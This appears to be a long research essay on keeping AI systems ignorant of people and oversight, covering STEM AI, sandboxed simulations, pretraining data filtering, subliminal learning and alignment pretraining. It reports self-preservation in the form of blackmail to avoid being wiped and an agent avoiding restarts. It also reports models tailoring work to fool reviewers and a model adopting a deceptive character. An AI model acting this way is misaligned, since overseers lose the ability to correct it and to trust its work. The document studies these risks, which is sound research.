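An AI that knew nothing about people could still prove theorems. In a formal system, a computer can check every step of a proof, so the AI can learn by attempting proofs and keeping the ones that pass. It doesn't need to know who wants a theorem proved or why.

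An AI trained in simulated Newtonian physics could also learn about physical objects. By practising on simulated beams and springs, it could learn to design a light bridge that holds a given load. It wouldn't know about traffic, and it wouldn't learn about transistors either, because Newtonian mechanics doesn't include electricity.

A 2020 proposal called STEM AI would allow much more. Developers would train a model on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would check that it never thinks about anything else by using transparency tools, which are meant to show what a network is representing. The aim is to get help with problems such as protein folding from a system that doesn't understand people well enough to trick them.

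One known weakness of the proposal is that a model that thinks only about its sandbox might still create another model that thinks about the outside. Another is that, since the first model's safety depends on not thinking about people, it could not help anyone make other AI systems safe for people. It might speed up the development of powerful technology, including better AI, without making that technology easier to control.

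### Societies without computers

Under Jacob Cannell's proposals, AIs could know a lot about one another but not about the machines they run on. In *Anthropomorphic AI and Sandboxed Virtual Universes* (2010), he imagined raising a community of AIs in a virtual world where they would reasonably believe they were human. They would not try to escape, because they would not believe there was anywhere to escape to. The designers would put information into the world when they built it, and after that information would only flow out.

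Cannell wanted these AIs to do research, which made it harder to keep them ignorant. To stop them thinking about AI, designers could make computers in the virtual world weaker and brains apparently more powerful. But he admitted that going too far would make the AIs less useful for developing technologies such as faster computers. As a compromise, he suggested separate worlds. One community would study brains in a world where computers lagged far behind, and another would study computers in a world where brains were far more powerful.

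One reader compared the plan to ten-year-old children trying to fool a brilliant adult manipulator. Cannell replied that keeping an AI in a box is a different problem when the AI doesn't know that the box or its builders exist. (How well a simulated world can hide its origin is partly a question for information theory.)

Cannell's 2022 proposal, *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, uses the simulated world mainly for tests. Agents grow up in low-tech societies that have magic instead of technology and no words for computation or simulation. The designers watch whether an agent that gains great powers uses them for others or for itself. For most agents, little more than a score leaves the simulation. Ignorance matters less here because the designers are testing the agent's design and don't need its discoveries. Cannell remarks that a genius raised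 in a village around 400 BCE might at best become a Plato, but would more likely become a farmer.

A design that passed would go through one more training run outside the simulation, where it would learn from human culture. It would then no longer be ignorant of people, so its good behaviour in a simulated village would be limited evidence of how it would behave afterwards. The simulated agents also know a lot about minds, since they live among others and Cannell hopes they will learn to care what others want. An agent like this in the warehouse might not know that computers exist, but if it ever heard about the technician, it would have some idea how to persuade them.

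### Machines without minds

Yudkowsky proposes nearly the reverse in Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, which describes an AI that understands physical objects and technology but can model minds only in certain approved ways. A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks on request, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists who avoided discussing what goes on inside the mind. Arbital lists several dangers this restriction might reduce, including that the AI manipulates its programmers or models people in so much detail that the models themselves can suffer.

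To enforce the restriction, the AI or its developers would have to notice every attempt to model a human or anything people have partly affected, which includes almost everything in an office or a factory. Developers could approve each new subject themselves, but Arbital notes that the AI might come up with a new one every second.

A weaker restriction comes from fiction. *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* reposts a list of principles that an imaginary civilisation would follow if it had to build a limited AI in a hurry. Yudkowsky says in *Let’s See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* that he was writing such a list for a fiction project. One principle, "Domaining", is that the AI should learn only what its task requires and should ideally think about separate subjects separately. For instance, while designing a tool to move molecules, it should not reason about its operators,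 even if it has a simple model of them for other purposes.

For a planner, keeping knowledge out of a calculation could work as well as ignorance. If the calculation that sets the length of the log has no access to what the AI knows about restarts, that knowledge cannot affect the choice. But if using the knowledge would raise the score, training would favour any leak of it into the calculation.

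Paul Christiano commented on the genie page that the idea was so unlikely to matter that it wasn't worth thinking about yet. He would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He also doubted that the idea would make the problem much easier. If an AI became dangerous as soon as it started thinking about people, he would take that as a sign that something was "deeply wrong" and would probably cause trouble in some other way.

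### The case against human models

*Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Kumar of DeepMind and Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the most careful case for withholding knowledge of people from an AI. It distinguishes what people would want on reflection from the procedures we use to judge what we want, such as approving a plan that looks good. The paper uses "human model" to mean a model that captures something of those procedures. Most safety research relied on such models because it tried to teach AI systems human values through people's choices and approval.

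Their main worry is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI knows about people. Suppose a city asks an AI to design its transit system, and officials examine the design before building it. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about officials, a design that looks good probably is good. If it also knows what officials find convincing, the design may look good only because the AI tailored it to convince them.

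In an invented example, half of the AI's designs are good, and officials approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, so 82% of approved designs are good. If knowledge of the officials helps the AI get 80% of its bad designs approved, only 53% of approved designs are good, even though the officials are as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, so the teacher learns less from a high mark.

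An AI's ignorance of people doesn't completely remove the problem. When officials reject a design, developers adjust the AI and try again. Over many rounds, this selects for versions whose flaws the officials miss, even if the AI has no model of the officials. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this pressure is weaker than when the AI itself searches for designs that people will approve, because it operates less often.

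They also worry about programming mistakes. If a bug makes an AI pursue the wrong goal without limit, they would rather the goal were about puzzles than about people. If an AI represents human preferences in detail, a single reversed sign could make it work against them. It is also close to being able to manipulate people, since it can predict which mistakes they will make. And if an AI cares about our values, others can threaten those values to control it.

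Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about what could happen if modelling people leads an AI to simulate something like a person. The simulation might be able to suffer. It might also act as an agent with its own aims inside the larger system, though they think human models make this only slightly more likely.

### What they concede

One difficulty Kumar and Garrabrant describe is that it isn't obvious what to do with an AI that knows nothing about people. Someone has to turn a useful task into an exact specification that doesn't mention people, and explicit specifications usually leave out something we care about. Even if an AI could prove any theorem or build anything atom by atom, giving people access to it would not obviously lead to a future they wanted.

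Tasks also contain information about the people who set them. A transit system is for passengers, so it is hard to state the problem without describing them, and even a puzzle contains some information about its designer. Finally, modelling people may be the best way to do well at many tasks, if the AI has to reproduce human ways of thinking that are hard to separate from human preferences.

Keeping an AI ignorant of people also makes it harder to supervise how it thinks. A closely supervised AI is likely to learn about people from their corrections, so developers may have to supervise it less to keep it ignorant.

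Kumar and Garrabrant leave open whether human models are a good idea. They conclude that if so, it is important to build them very well, and if not, it is best not to build them at all. Developers should therefore decide early. Kumar and Garrabrant think an AI that learns in a computer-generated virtual environment is much less likely to develop human models than one that learns from human text and video.

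### Could a scientist lack self-awareness?

In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky about what a narrow AI might be able to do, Ngo suggested training one AI to prove theorems set by another. He expected that the first AI could become far better than people at this without having goals about the real world. Because evolution had shaped human brains for survival and hardly at all for science, he thought it should be much easier to build an AI that matched Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world.

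Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by memorising vast numbers of shallow patterns and searching widely among them. A separate program could direct the search without reflecting on itself. But he said Ngo was underestimating how much different abilities have in common. People prove theorems with reasoning their ancestors used to make stone tools and deal with each other, so an AI that learned this reasoning for mathematics might be close to being able to manipulate people.

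He considered science more dangerous than theorem proving. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific answer. A scientist also has to form hypotheses about the real world and often has to design experiments, which means searching for actions with particular effects. Ngo thought an AI scientist could plausibly learn from data that was more like a file of particle-collider results than like what a body sees and hears, though he did not claim that such files alone would be enough. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that only analysed data it had not helped produce might be less dangerous, though training could still produce an active scientist as a simple way to do the job.

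Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement about self-awareness was mostly about which abilities training produces without rewarding them. Ngo doubted that an AI would start modelling itself unprompted, and he had a similar doubt about long-term memory. An AI trained only on experiments lasting hours or days might lose track of what it was doing after a week. Yudkowsky answered with a language model that, as he recalled, had trained on passages of about 380 tokens, or pieces of words, and could then handle 4,000. Ngo was not surprised by a tenfold increase. In this example an ability did extend beyond what training had rewarded, but only to a longer version of the same task. Going from analysing data to modelling oneself is a much larger step.

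Yudkowsky then asked, "But what is it we do with the intelligence thus weakened?" He wanted a "pivotal act", something the first builders of very powerful AI could do to stop others from destroying the world with it. He knew of no machine-checkable proof that could achieve this, but would have turned to that research at once if he had. Ngo hoped that limited systems could help with safety research, though he admitted he had not been specific. He also expected them to create great wealth and useful scientific advances.

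### What a chip designer has to know

To design a faster computer chip that someone can make, an AI needs to know more than engineering. It needs to know in detail how existing factories work and which tools are available. It also has to know how compilers turn programs into instructions for the chip, and probably needs to see samples of code. It needs a description of what the chip is for, and ideally a conversation in English about whether to trade speed for lower power use. An AI with all this information would know about computers, and could learn a good deal about the people who build and use them.

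One strict proposal would allow only training data that would be just as likely in a universe where octopus-like minds built the AI and atoms followed different laws. This rule would exclude most knowledge of real industries, because factories depend on our chemistry and on what people buy. The AI might still handle a few narrow parts of making a chip, such as arranging components once engineers had written down the constraints. A less restricted AI could design the chip, plan the factory and negotiate with suppliers, so it would be much more useful. The narrow AI might then be most valuable as a safe subject for testing methods of controlling other systems.

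*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) later proposed a "Scientist AI" that would keep its knowledge but lack agency. It would only estimate how probable an answer is under given conditions, with no freedom to choose among outputs. If this worked, the AI could know all about off switches without having any goal that a shutdown would frustrate. It could also help people build safer AI, which STEM AI could not. But the training method would still matter, because a system that only makes predictions can learn to steer events if its forecasts affect the outcomes and its training rewards the effect, as in the biased coin example.

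### The theorems of 2026

In 2026, AI systems proved major theorems, including some that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Theorem proving now looks much more valuable than it did to sceptics who considered it a neat tool that would change little. No proof has yet stopped anyone from building dangerous AI, so theorem proving doesn't meet Yudkowsky's demand, but that is a very high standard for usefulness.

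The results are much weaker evidence that an ignorant AI could be useful, because many came from general-purpose language models made by companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI. These models learn from human writing about computers, AI companies and off switches as well as mathematics. Their success shows that AI can do research-level mathematics, but not that it could do so without the other knowledge. The results don't settle the disagreement about self-awareness either. The models had already learned enough from texts about AI to describe themselves, so we can't tell whether training on mathematics alone would have led to self-modelling.

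Narrower systems are more relevant, though their achievements are smaller. DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) included a language model trained on about 100 million computer-generated examples instead of human proofs. It solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, close to the average for a gold medallist. However, people had to translate the problems into its formal language, and olympiad geometry is a small field with fixed rules. DeepMind's AlphaProof covered more of mathematics but relied more on human writing, because it was trained on formal problems that a language model had translated from ordinary mathematical language.

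It is unclear how much of their general knowledge the 2026 systems needed. They may have needed the mathematical literature but not novels or news. Developers could test this by training a similar model on mathematics alone and comparing it with those systems. Even that model would learn something about people, because mathematical papers name their authors and often thank colleagues and funders.

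There is less reason, though, to withhold knowledge of people from an AI that writes formal proofs. Kumar and Garrabrant feared that an AI which understood its judges would learn to impress them, but a proof checker accepts or rejects each step by fixed rules, however well the AI understands people. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. No comparable checker exists for the whole design of a transit system or a new chip, so people have to judge it. An AI's ignorance of its judges would be most useful on those tasks, but they would also be the hardest to do without knowing about people.

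## Can chosen knowledge be removed without harming the rest?

An AI that learned only mathematics would know almost nothing else. Developers could instead start with the usual broad collection of human writing and remove one subject. If this worked well enough, an AI could know about chemistry, trade and office life but lack the one fact that would give it a reason to resist being stopped. The main method is pretraining data filtering, which developers have so far tried mostly on dangerous technical knowledge, such as how to make weapons.

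### Scoring documents and choosing a threshold

A language model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. To filter that text, developers build a classifier, a smaller program that scores each document by how likely it is to concern the unwanted subject. They discard every document that scores above a threshold and train a model from scratch on the rest.

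Wherever they put the threshold, they will make mistakes. Suppose a collection contains a million documents, of which 10,000 are about the unwanted subject. An invented classifier might give these results:

| Threshold | Unwanted documents kept | Harmless documents lost |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Middle | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Strict | 100 | 150,000 |

At the middle threshold, the classifier flags only 2% of harmless documents. But harmless documents outnumber unwanted ones 99 to 1, so more than two-thirds of the documents the developers discard are harmless.

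Making an existing model forget something would be cheaper than training it again from scratch, but the forgetting tends not to last. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, note that several hundred steps of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) could consistently undo earlier safeguards of this kind. They hoped that a model that had never learned something would be harder to teach.

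### Weapons and viruses

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, tried to remove knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from models at Anthropic. They compared six classifiers on test documents written by language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model given written instructions, did best but was too expensive to run on all the pretraining data. They instead used a much smaller model, which they had fine-tuned for the job and which did almost as well.

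Chen and colleagues also tried combining the two, but models trained on the text that got through did slightly better on weapons questions than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones on which the large classifier had done well. A classifier's test score is therefore a poor guide to how well it will filter.

The main experiment compared pairs of models, one trained on filtered text and the other on the same number of unfiltered documents. With the filter, accuracy on multiple-choice weapons questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so the filter removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points that the unfiltered model had scored above chance, or a third. This effect is real but small, and even the unfiltered model knew little about weapons. At this threshold, the filter caused no significant loss in general knowledge,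 ordinary chemistry and biology, prose, code or mathematics, though the mathematics results were noisier than the others.

O'Brien and colleagues got a much larger effect in a narrower subject, the biology that might help someone make a dangerous virus. They used a language model to list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. Over 90% of the pretraining documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks, and a classifier could examine the rest. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 550 billion tokens.

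Always picking the longest answer gets 46% right on the standard multiple-choice test for this subject. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and made a second version in which the model judges each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and the researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology.

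The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models remained resistant throughout, more than ten times as long as models with earlier safeguards. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles quickly undid one of those earlier safeguards but did not affect the filtered models' knowledge of dangerous biology.

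300 million tokens is a small amount, less than a thousandth of the text the models had already learned from, and anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning could probably run many more. O'Brien and colleagues think the real obstacle would be a shortage of good text, since the documents and tests they used had cost their makers over $200,000.

Filtering gave no protection when someone supplied the missing facts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. Filtered models did well when given the abstract, as the unfiltered model did, because they could still read and use facts they hadn't learned in training. A technique called circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its processing of a chosen subject, reduced models' ability to use the supplied text. But no combination of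 defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

For an AI that packs parcels, the equivalent of the abstract would be a maintenance notice in its log folder. Developers who filtered its training text would also have to check everything it could read while working.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching falsehoods by having a language model rewrite the dangerous documents with errors and adding the results to the training text. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores on the real questions. They suspect that even false biology taught the models enough of the subject's vocabulary to guess better. So developers who want an AI to believe that nobody ever restarts it can't assume that training it on documents that say so will work.

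### Filtering single tokens

A page about growing vegetables indoors may mention salmonella once. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep the mention or remove the whole page. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that the early language model GPT-2 learned some basic French from passages quoted in English documents. They therefore filtered tokens instead of documents.

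Researchers tried to remove a model's knowledge of medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while leaving its knowledge of biology intact. A classifier marked the medical tokens in each document. In one version, the model still read these tokens but did not learn to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaced them, so the model never saw them.

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They measured the damage from filtering by how much computing an ordinary model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. To match the largest model trained with placeholders, an ordinary model would need about one 7,000th of the computing used to train the filtered model. With document filtering, it would need about one 30th. In their experiments, the computing needed grows roughly with the square of a model's size, so the 1.8-billion-parameter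 model trained with placeholders predicts medical text about as well as an ordinary model with 21 million parameters, while the one trained with document filtering does about as well as an ordinary model with 330 million.

The factor grew with the size of the model. To see why, suppose the error on medical text falls as a power of the computing C, as aC^(−α) for ordinary models and bC^(−β) for filtered ones. Filtered models improve more slowly, so β is smaller than α. If C′ is the computing with which an ordinary model matches the filtered one, then

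C / C′ = (b/a)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The last exponent is positive, so the gap between filtered and ordinary models widens as computing increases, though filtered models still get better at medicine as they grow.

The largest filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. In free-form answers, they used medical terms, but almost always wrongly, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. They did slightly worse in biology but no worse in other subjects.

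When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate for a poor classifier, because it removes nearly all the unwanted text and larger models can learn the wanted subjects from what is left. But stricter thresholds also made models worse at everything else.

A filtered model still carries some information about what it is missing. Rathi and Radford used a simple probe on the models' internal activity and could tell medical tokens from others almost as reliably in the filtered models as in ordinary ones. When they trained models to refuse health questions, the ones with placeholders learned this better than the unfiltered model. They attribute this to a model's ability to distinguish words it has practised on from words it hasn't. This helps anyone who wants refusals but is a drawback for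 anyone relying on the model's ignorance, although nothing in these experiments made a model look for the missing knowledge.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend might reverse in much larger models, which might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses.

### A model that could still hack

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot tried removing a subject from a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model had become steadily better at breaking into software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot traced the skill to security material scattered through its general training data and to security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks, and compared the resulting model with one trained on everything.

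The test used recently discovered flaws in real software such as the Linux kernel. The model received a program's source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. The version with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of tasks and the released version on 81%. The model's predecessor, Kimi K3, succeeded on 33.3%, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

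Removing the material doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model kept about five-sixths of the improvement over K3. The obvious explanation is that breaking into a program takes much the same skills as repairing one. Both require reading code closely, working out what it will do with strange input, and trying again after a failure. Moonshot wanted its model to have these skills. The case fits well with Yudkowsky's example of a driving system that can't learn to handle red cars without also learning to handle blue ones.

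However, the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate general skill. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a version of K3 with further training, and the removal applied only to that later training. Any hacking material in K3's original pretraining was still included, and some of the 81% may come from it. To find out how much, someone would have to pretrain a model of this size without security material. Until then, we can say that a large amount of general training brought out a skill after developers had removed the training material aimed at it.

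The two tests require different things, which is why this result looks like the opposite of Rathi and Radford's trend. Skill at coding doesn't reveal which drug treats which disease, because someone has to find that out and write it down. But a flaw in a program is in the source code, which the model is given during the test. This makes the test closer to O'Brien and colleagues' questions with the abstract attached. Filtering works best on facts that a model would have to be told, and less well on skills it can build from other skills or facts it can work out from the material it is given.

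### A love of cats in lists of numbers

All of these filters judge text by its subject. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from text unrelated to that trait, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved cats, and had it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded answers containing anything except numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. The student had never seen the instruction about cats, but when asked for its favourite animal, it named cats more often than it had before fine-tuning.

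A classifier looking for text about cats would not have flagged those lists. The teacher's instruction slightly changes which numbers the teacher tends to produce. When the student is trained to match those tendencies, the easiest adjustment to its parameters may also make it favour cats. An earlier study that Nief and colleagues cite found that the effect came from the few places where the teacher and student would have predicted different numbers, and that leaving those places out of the training eliminated it.

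Subliminal learning is fragile. Researchers often fine-tune a model with LoRA, which adds a small set of new parameters and leaves the originals unchanged. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning was strongest when this added set was of medium size, and that it disappeared when they adjusted all of the model's parameters. It also depended on the wording around the question. In one set-up, a student model that had learned from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in about 50% of its answers when the standard opening instructions were the same as in training, but in only 13% when there were no instructions. Before training, the figure was 9%.

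This makes subliminal learning a modest threat to pretraining filters. Nief and colleagues saw no effect when training adjusted every parameter, as pretraining does. Cloud and colleagues also found that teacher and student had to start from the same underlying model, and a model trained from scratch on human writing has no such teacher. The risk is greater when developers fine-tune a filtered model on text written by a closely related model, such as an unfiltered version that shares its early training.

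The models also passed on a preference, and no experiment transmitted a fact such as "this computer has an off switch" through a list of numbers. But a preference could still matter in the warehouse. A teacher that had learned to write long logs might pass on that habit through data about something else, and the student would then prevent restarts without knowing about them.

### Compact subjects and scattered ones

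Filtering worked for dangerous biology, but other researchers had less success with toxic language. Models trained on less toxic text were sometimes easier to push into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training text, which a filter can remove. Rudeness or a tendency to go along with harmful requests needs no precise knowledge, and a model can learn it from almost any part of the text.

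Knowledge that people run computers and turn them off is factual, like knowledge of virology, but it is harder to filter out because, like rudeness, it appears in many kinds of text, including novels, office manuals and news reports. If a subject appears in 0.1% of a collection of 500 million documents and a filter misses 1% of those, 5,000 documents get through. If the subject appears in 30% of the collection, the same filter lets through 1.5 million. To let through only 5,000, it could miss just one relevant document in 30,000, and it would have to discard or cut text from nearly a third of the collection. None of the experiments comes close to that accuracy. Rathi and Radford's best token classifier disagreed with their reference labels about 11% of the time.

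Token filtering would save more of the good text, but the result would be full of holes. A story in which a placeholder stands wherever someone restarts a machine still describes the work stopping, the worker swearing and the work starting again. (Whether a model could fill in such gaps is a matter for the evidence on inference.)

Avoiding a restart also takes much less knowledge than making a virus. Someone who wants to make a virus needs many facts that fit together, and a model that knows only a third or a tenth of those facts may be useless to that person. The tests above measure this sort of partial loss, which makes sense for weapons. An agent that wants to avoid a restart needs to know only that restarts happen and that something it does affects them. It could learn the first from a single surviving sentence and the second from its own scores. A model that knows as little about computers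 as a 7,000-fold loss would imply might still know that they can be turned off.

A shortage of expert text might slow relearning about viruses, but not about off switches, which any user could describe to a filtered model in a few words. The open-book results suggest that the model would understand the description. Filtering is therefore more realistic for a narrower body of text, such as detailed writing about how companies test and supervise AI systems, which is closer in size and kind to the subjects that researchers have managed to remove.

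## What would be lost if a model knew nothing of AI labs and oversight?

Writing about AI is a smaller target for a filter than everything that mentions computers, but it covers very different material. Developers could withhold:

- general facts, such as that companies build AI systems, run them and can switch them off
- discussion of AI misbehaviour, from *2001: A Space Odyssey* to research papers on how an AI might deceive its makers
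- details of how developers train, test and supervise a particular model.

People give two reasons for removing text about AI labs and oversight from a model's training data. The first is that a model can't plan around a shutdown it knows nothing about. The second is that a language model learns to continue text, so one trained on many stories about rebellious AIs may behave like those AIs once someone tells it that it is an AI.

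These reasons call for different filters. A filter meant to keep a model ignorant of off switches may have to remove every mention of them, because the model could learn about them from a single remaining sentence. If the concern is that the model will imitate stories, it might be enough to remove most of them or add better ones, since imitation presumably depends on how common the stories are.

### Stories that might come true

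Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote about the second worry in March 2025 and called it self-fulfilling misalignment. An AI is misaligned if it acts on aims its developers don't want it to have. The hypothesis is that text predicting misaligned AI helps to produce it. Turner thinks the mechanism is probably real, but in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* he calls the hypothesis "pretty hypothetical".

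Turner points out that the misbehaviour researchers find in AI systems looks suspiciously like what earlier writers predicted. The writers may have been right, researchers may find only what they are looking for, or the models may have learned the misbehaviour from the predictions.

A small experiment that Transformer describes shows how a model could turn a description of a chatbot into its own behaviour. Researchers fine-tuned a model on text that included the statements that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When they later told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German.

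Something similar happened by accident at Anthropic, which had published transcripts from an experiment in which a model deceived its trainers. During training, a later model, Claude 4, sometimes took on the character of that deceptive AI. Anthropic thought the transcripts were the likely cause and had to take extra steps to remove the behaviour.

One reader of the article, a science-fiction writer, objected that a sufficiently intelligent AI would see a reason to resist being turned off even if it had never read any fiction. The objection is fair for planners that know about shutdown, but it doesn't explain why a model would adopt a character from one particular set of transcripts.

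### Training one model on four accounts of AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One model learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more learned from the unfiltered text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

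The keyword filter removed any document that named an AI company, an AI safety organisation or a fictional villain such as HAL 9000, or that used a technical term such as "large language models". It also removed documents that combined a word like "robot" with a word like "dangerous". Together these rules removed 9.3% of the pretraining text.

The researchers wanted the filter to catch all 230 sample documents about conflict between people and other intelligent beings, and accepted many false alarms. "Transformer" was on the list because it names a kind of neural network, so the filter would presumably also have removed articles about the electricity grid. Basic knowledge of AI survived because a document could mention AI in passing without breaking any of the rules. Removing the general facts too would probably mean removing far more text.

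The test had 4,174 questions, each offering a good and a bad choice. In one question, the model is designing its successor and could secretly make it loyal to the model's own goals. Most of the questions came from articles about AI safety, and the artificial documents described similar situations. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and no documents matched them. The table shows how often each model made the bad choice.

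| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped much more. Doing both reduced bad choices on the article questions to 4%. After further training, doing both was only slightly better than adding good examples alone (7% against 9%).

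The gap between 45% and 31% is less impressive given that guessing would give 50%. Always picking the first option would too, because Tice and colleagues asked every question in both orders. The model trained on ordinary text was the most inclined to choose by position, so its 45% may partly reflect a weakness at multiple-choice tests. A version given the bad examples only in its last billion tokens of training is stronger evidence that text can do harm. It made the bad choice on nearly three-quarters of the article questions, more than guessing can explain.

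The filtered model averaged 48% on seven tests of general ability and the ordinary one 49%, but none of these tests measured what a model knew about AI. A personality test provided limited evidence of what the filtered model lacked. When the researchers told it that it was an AI and asked how it would respond to various situations, its answers were closer to random than the ordinary model's, and it scored worse on traits such as psychopathy. Tice and colleagues think it had little idea of how an AI system should behave.

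### What survived further training

Before releasing a model, developers train it further on conversations and on people's preferences between answers. Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, then told each one that it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The last column of the table shows the results. The model with good examples still did best, but the model that had read about badly behaved AIs throughout its training now did better than the one that had read only ordinary text.

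Simple imitation would not lead to this result. The reason may be that a model with a clear idea of bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. Timing also mattered, since models given the bad examples only late in training still made the bad choice more than 40% of the time.

Fine-tuning on bad medical or risky financial advice made all four models misbehave widely, whether or not they had read the good examples. OLMo 2, an openly available model of similar size that had never seen the artificial documents, made the bad choice only 8% of the time under the same instruction, so ordinary training can evidently produce scores this low too.

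The most direct challenge is OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of its o4-mini on 230,000 of the same good documents and another copy on 230,000 of the bad ones. A third copy was trained on neither. OpenAI then trained all three to reason through math and coding problems, with no safety training that might hide the effect.

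On the original questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the gaps between them were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the models trained on good and bad examples behaved similarly, and both behaved at least as well as the model trained without the documents. On one test of concern for human wellbeing, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on good examples. When the models worked as agents, all three had similar average scores. OpenAI suggests that training on documents about alignment may have mattered more than how the AIs in those documents behaved.

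This is good evidence that this particular set of documents has little effect. It is weaker evidence about filtering, because all three copies had already learned from ordinary internet text. The added text, about 340 million tokens, may also have been too little.

Misbehaviour can also come from the teacher model whose answers developers use for fine-tuning. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, investigated why a version of Google's Gemini resorted to blackmail in a very contrived test. Replacing the teacher's answers to a small set of prompts with a different teacher's removed the behaviour, but deleting those prompts did not. Engels and Nanda conclude that Gemini had largely inherited the blackmail from its teacher. The teacher could have picked it up from stories, but filtering Gemini's own pretraining data would not have helped.

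Text about AI clearly affects how small models answer questions about similar situations, but it is still uncertain whether such text has much effect on what large models do in realistic work.

### Explaining the reasons

In a fictional test, a model working through a company's email learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and that the same engineer is having an affair. Anthropic's earlier Claude models often blackmailed the engineer by threatening to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in *Teaching Claude Why*.

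They concluded that safety training had focused on ordinary chat. In an unfamiliar task with email tools, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AIs in such stories. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Both observations fit Turner's hypothesis.

Their remedy, however, was to train the model on more text about AI: documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and stories about AIs behaving admirably. In the best version, blackmail fell from 65% of runs to 19%, although the stories weren't written to address blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

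Stories had worked poorly for Tice and colleagues, who rewrote novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to include a loyal AI companion. The Anthropic stories may have worked better because they described the characters' reasons as well as their actions, but the models were also different.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues tested how much the reasons mattered. They trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI turning down a chance to misbehave, in situations much like the tests. Misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, misbehaviour fell to 3%, and adding more examples reduced it to about 1%. The researchers got the same result with one twenty-eighth as much text by training the model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas. That model also did better in a broader audit of its behaviour.

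These results support teaching a model why it should behave well. They don't show how much of the benefit came from the model's knowledge of its own situation, because the constitution also teaches values, and the advice was about other people's problems. The results also don't include a comparison with a model that knew nothing about AI. Such a model might not have blackmailed anyone either, at least until it learned from the emails what being wiped would mean.

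### Understanding a request to stop

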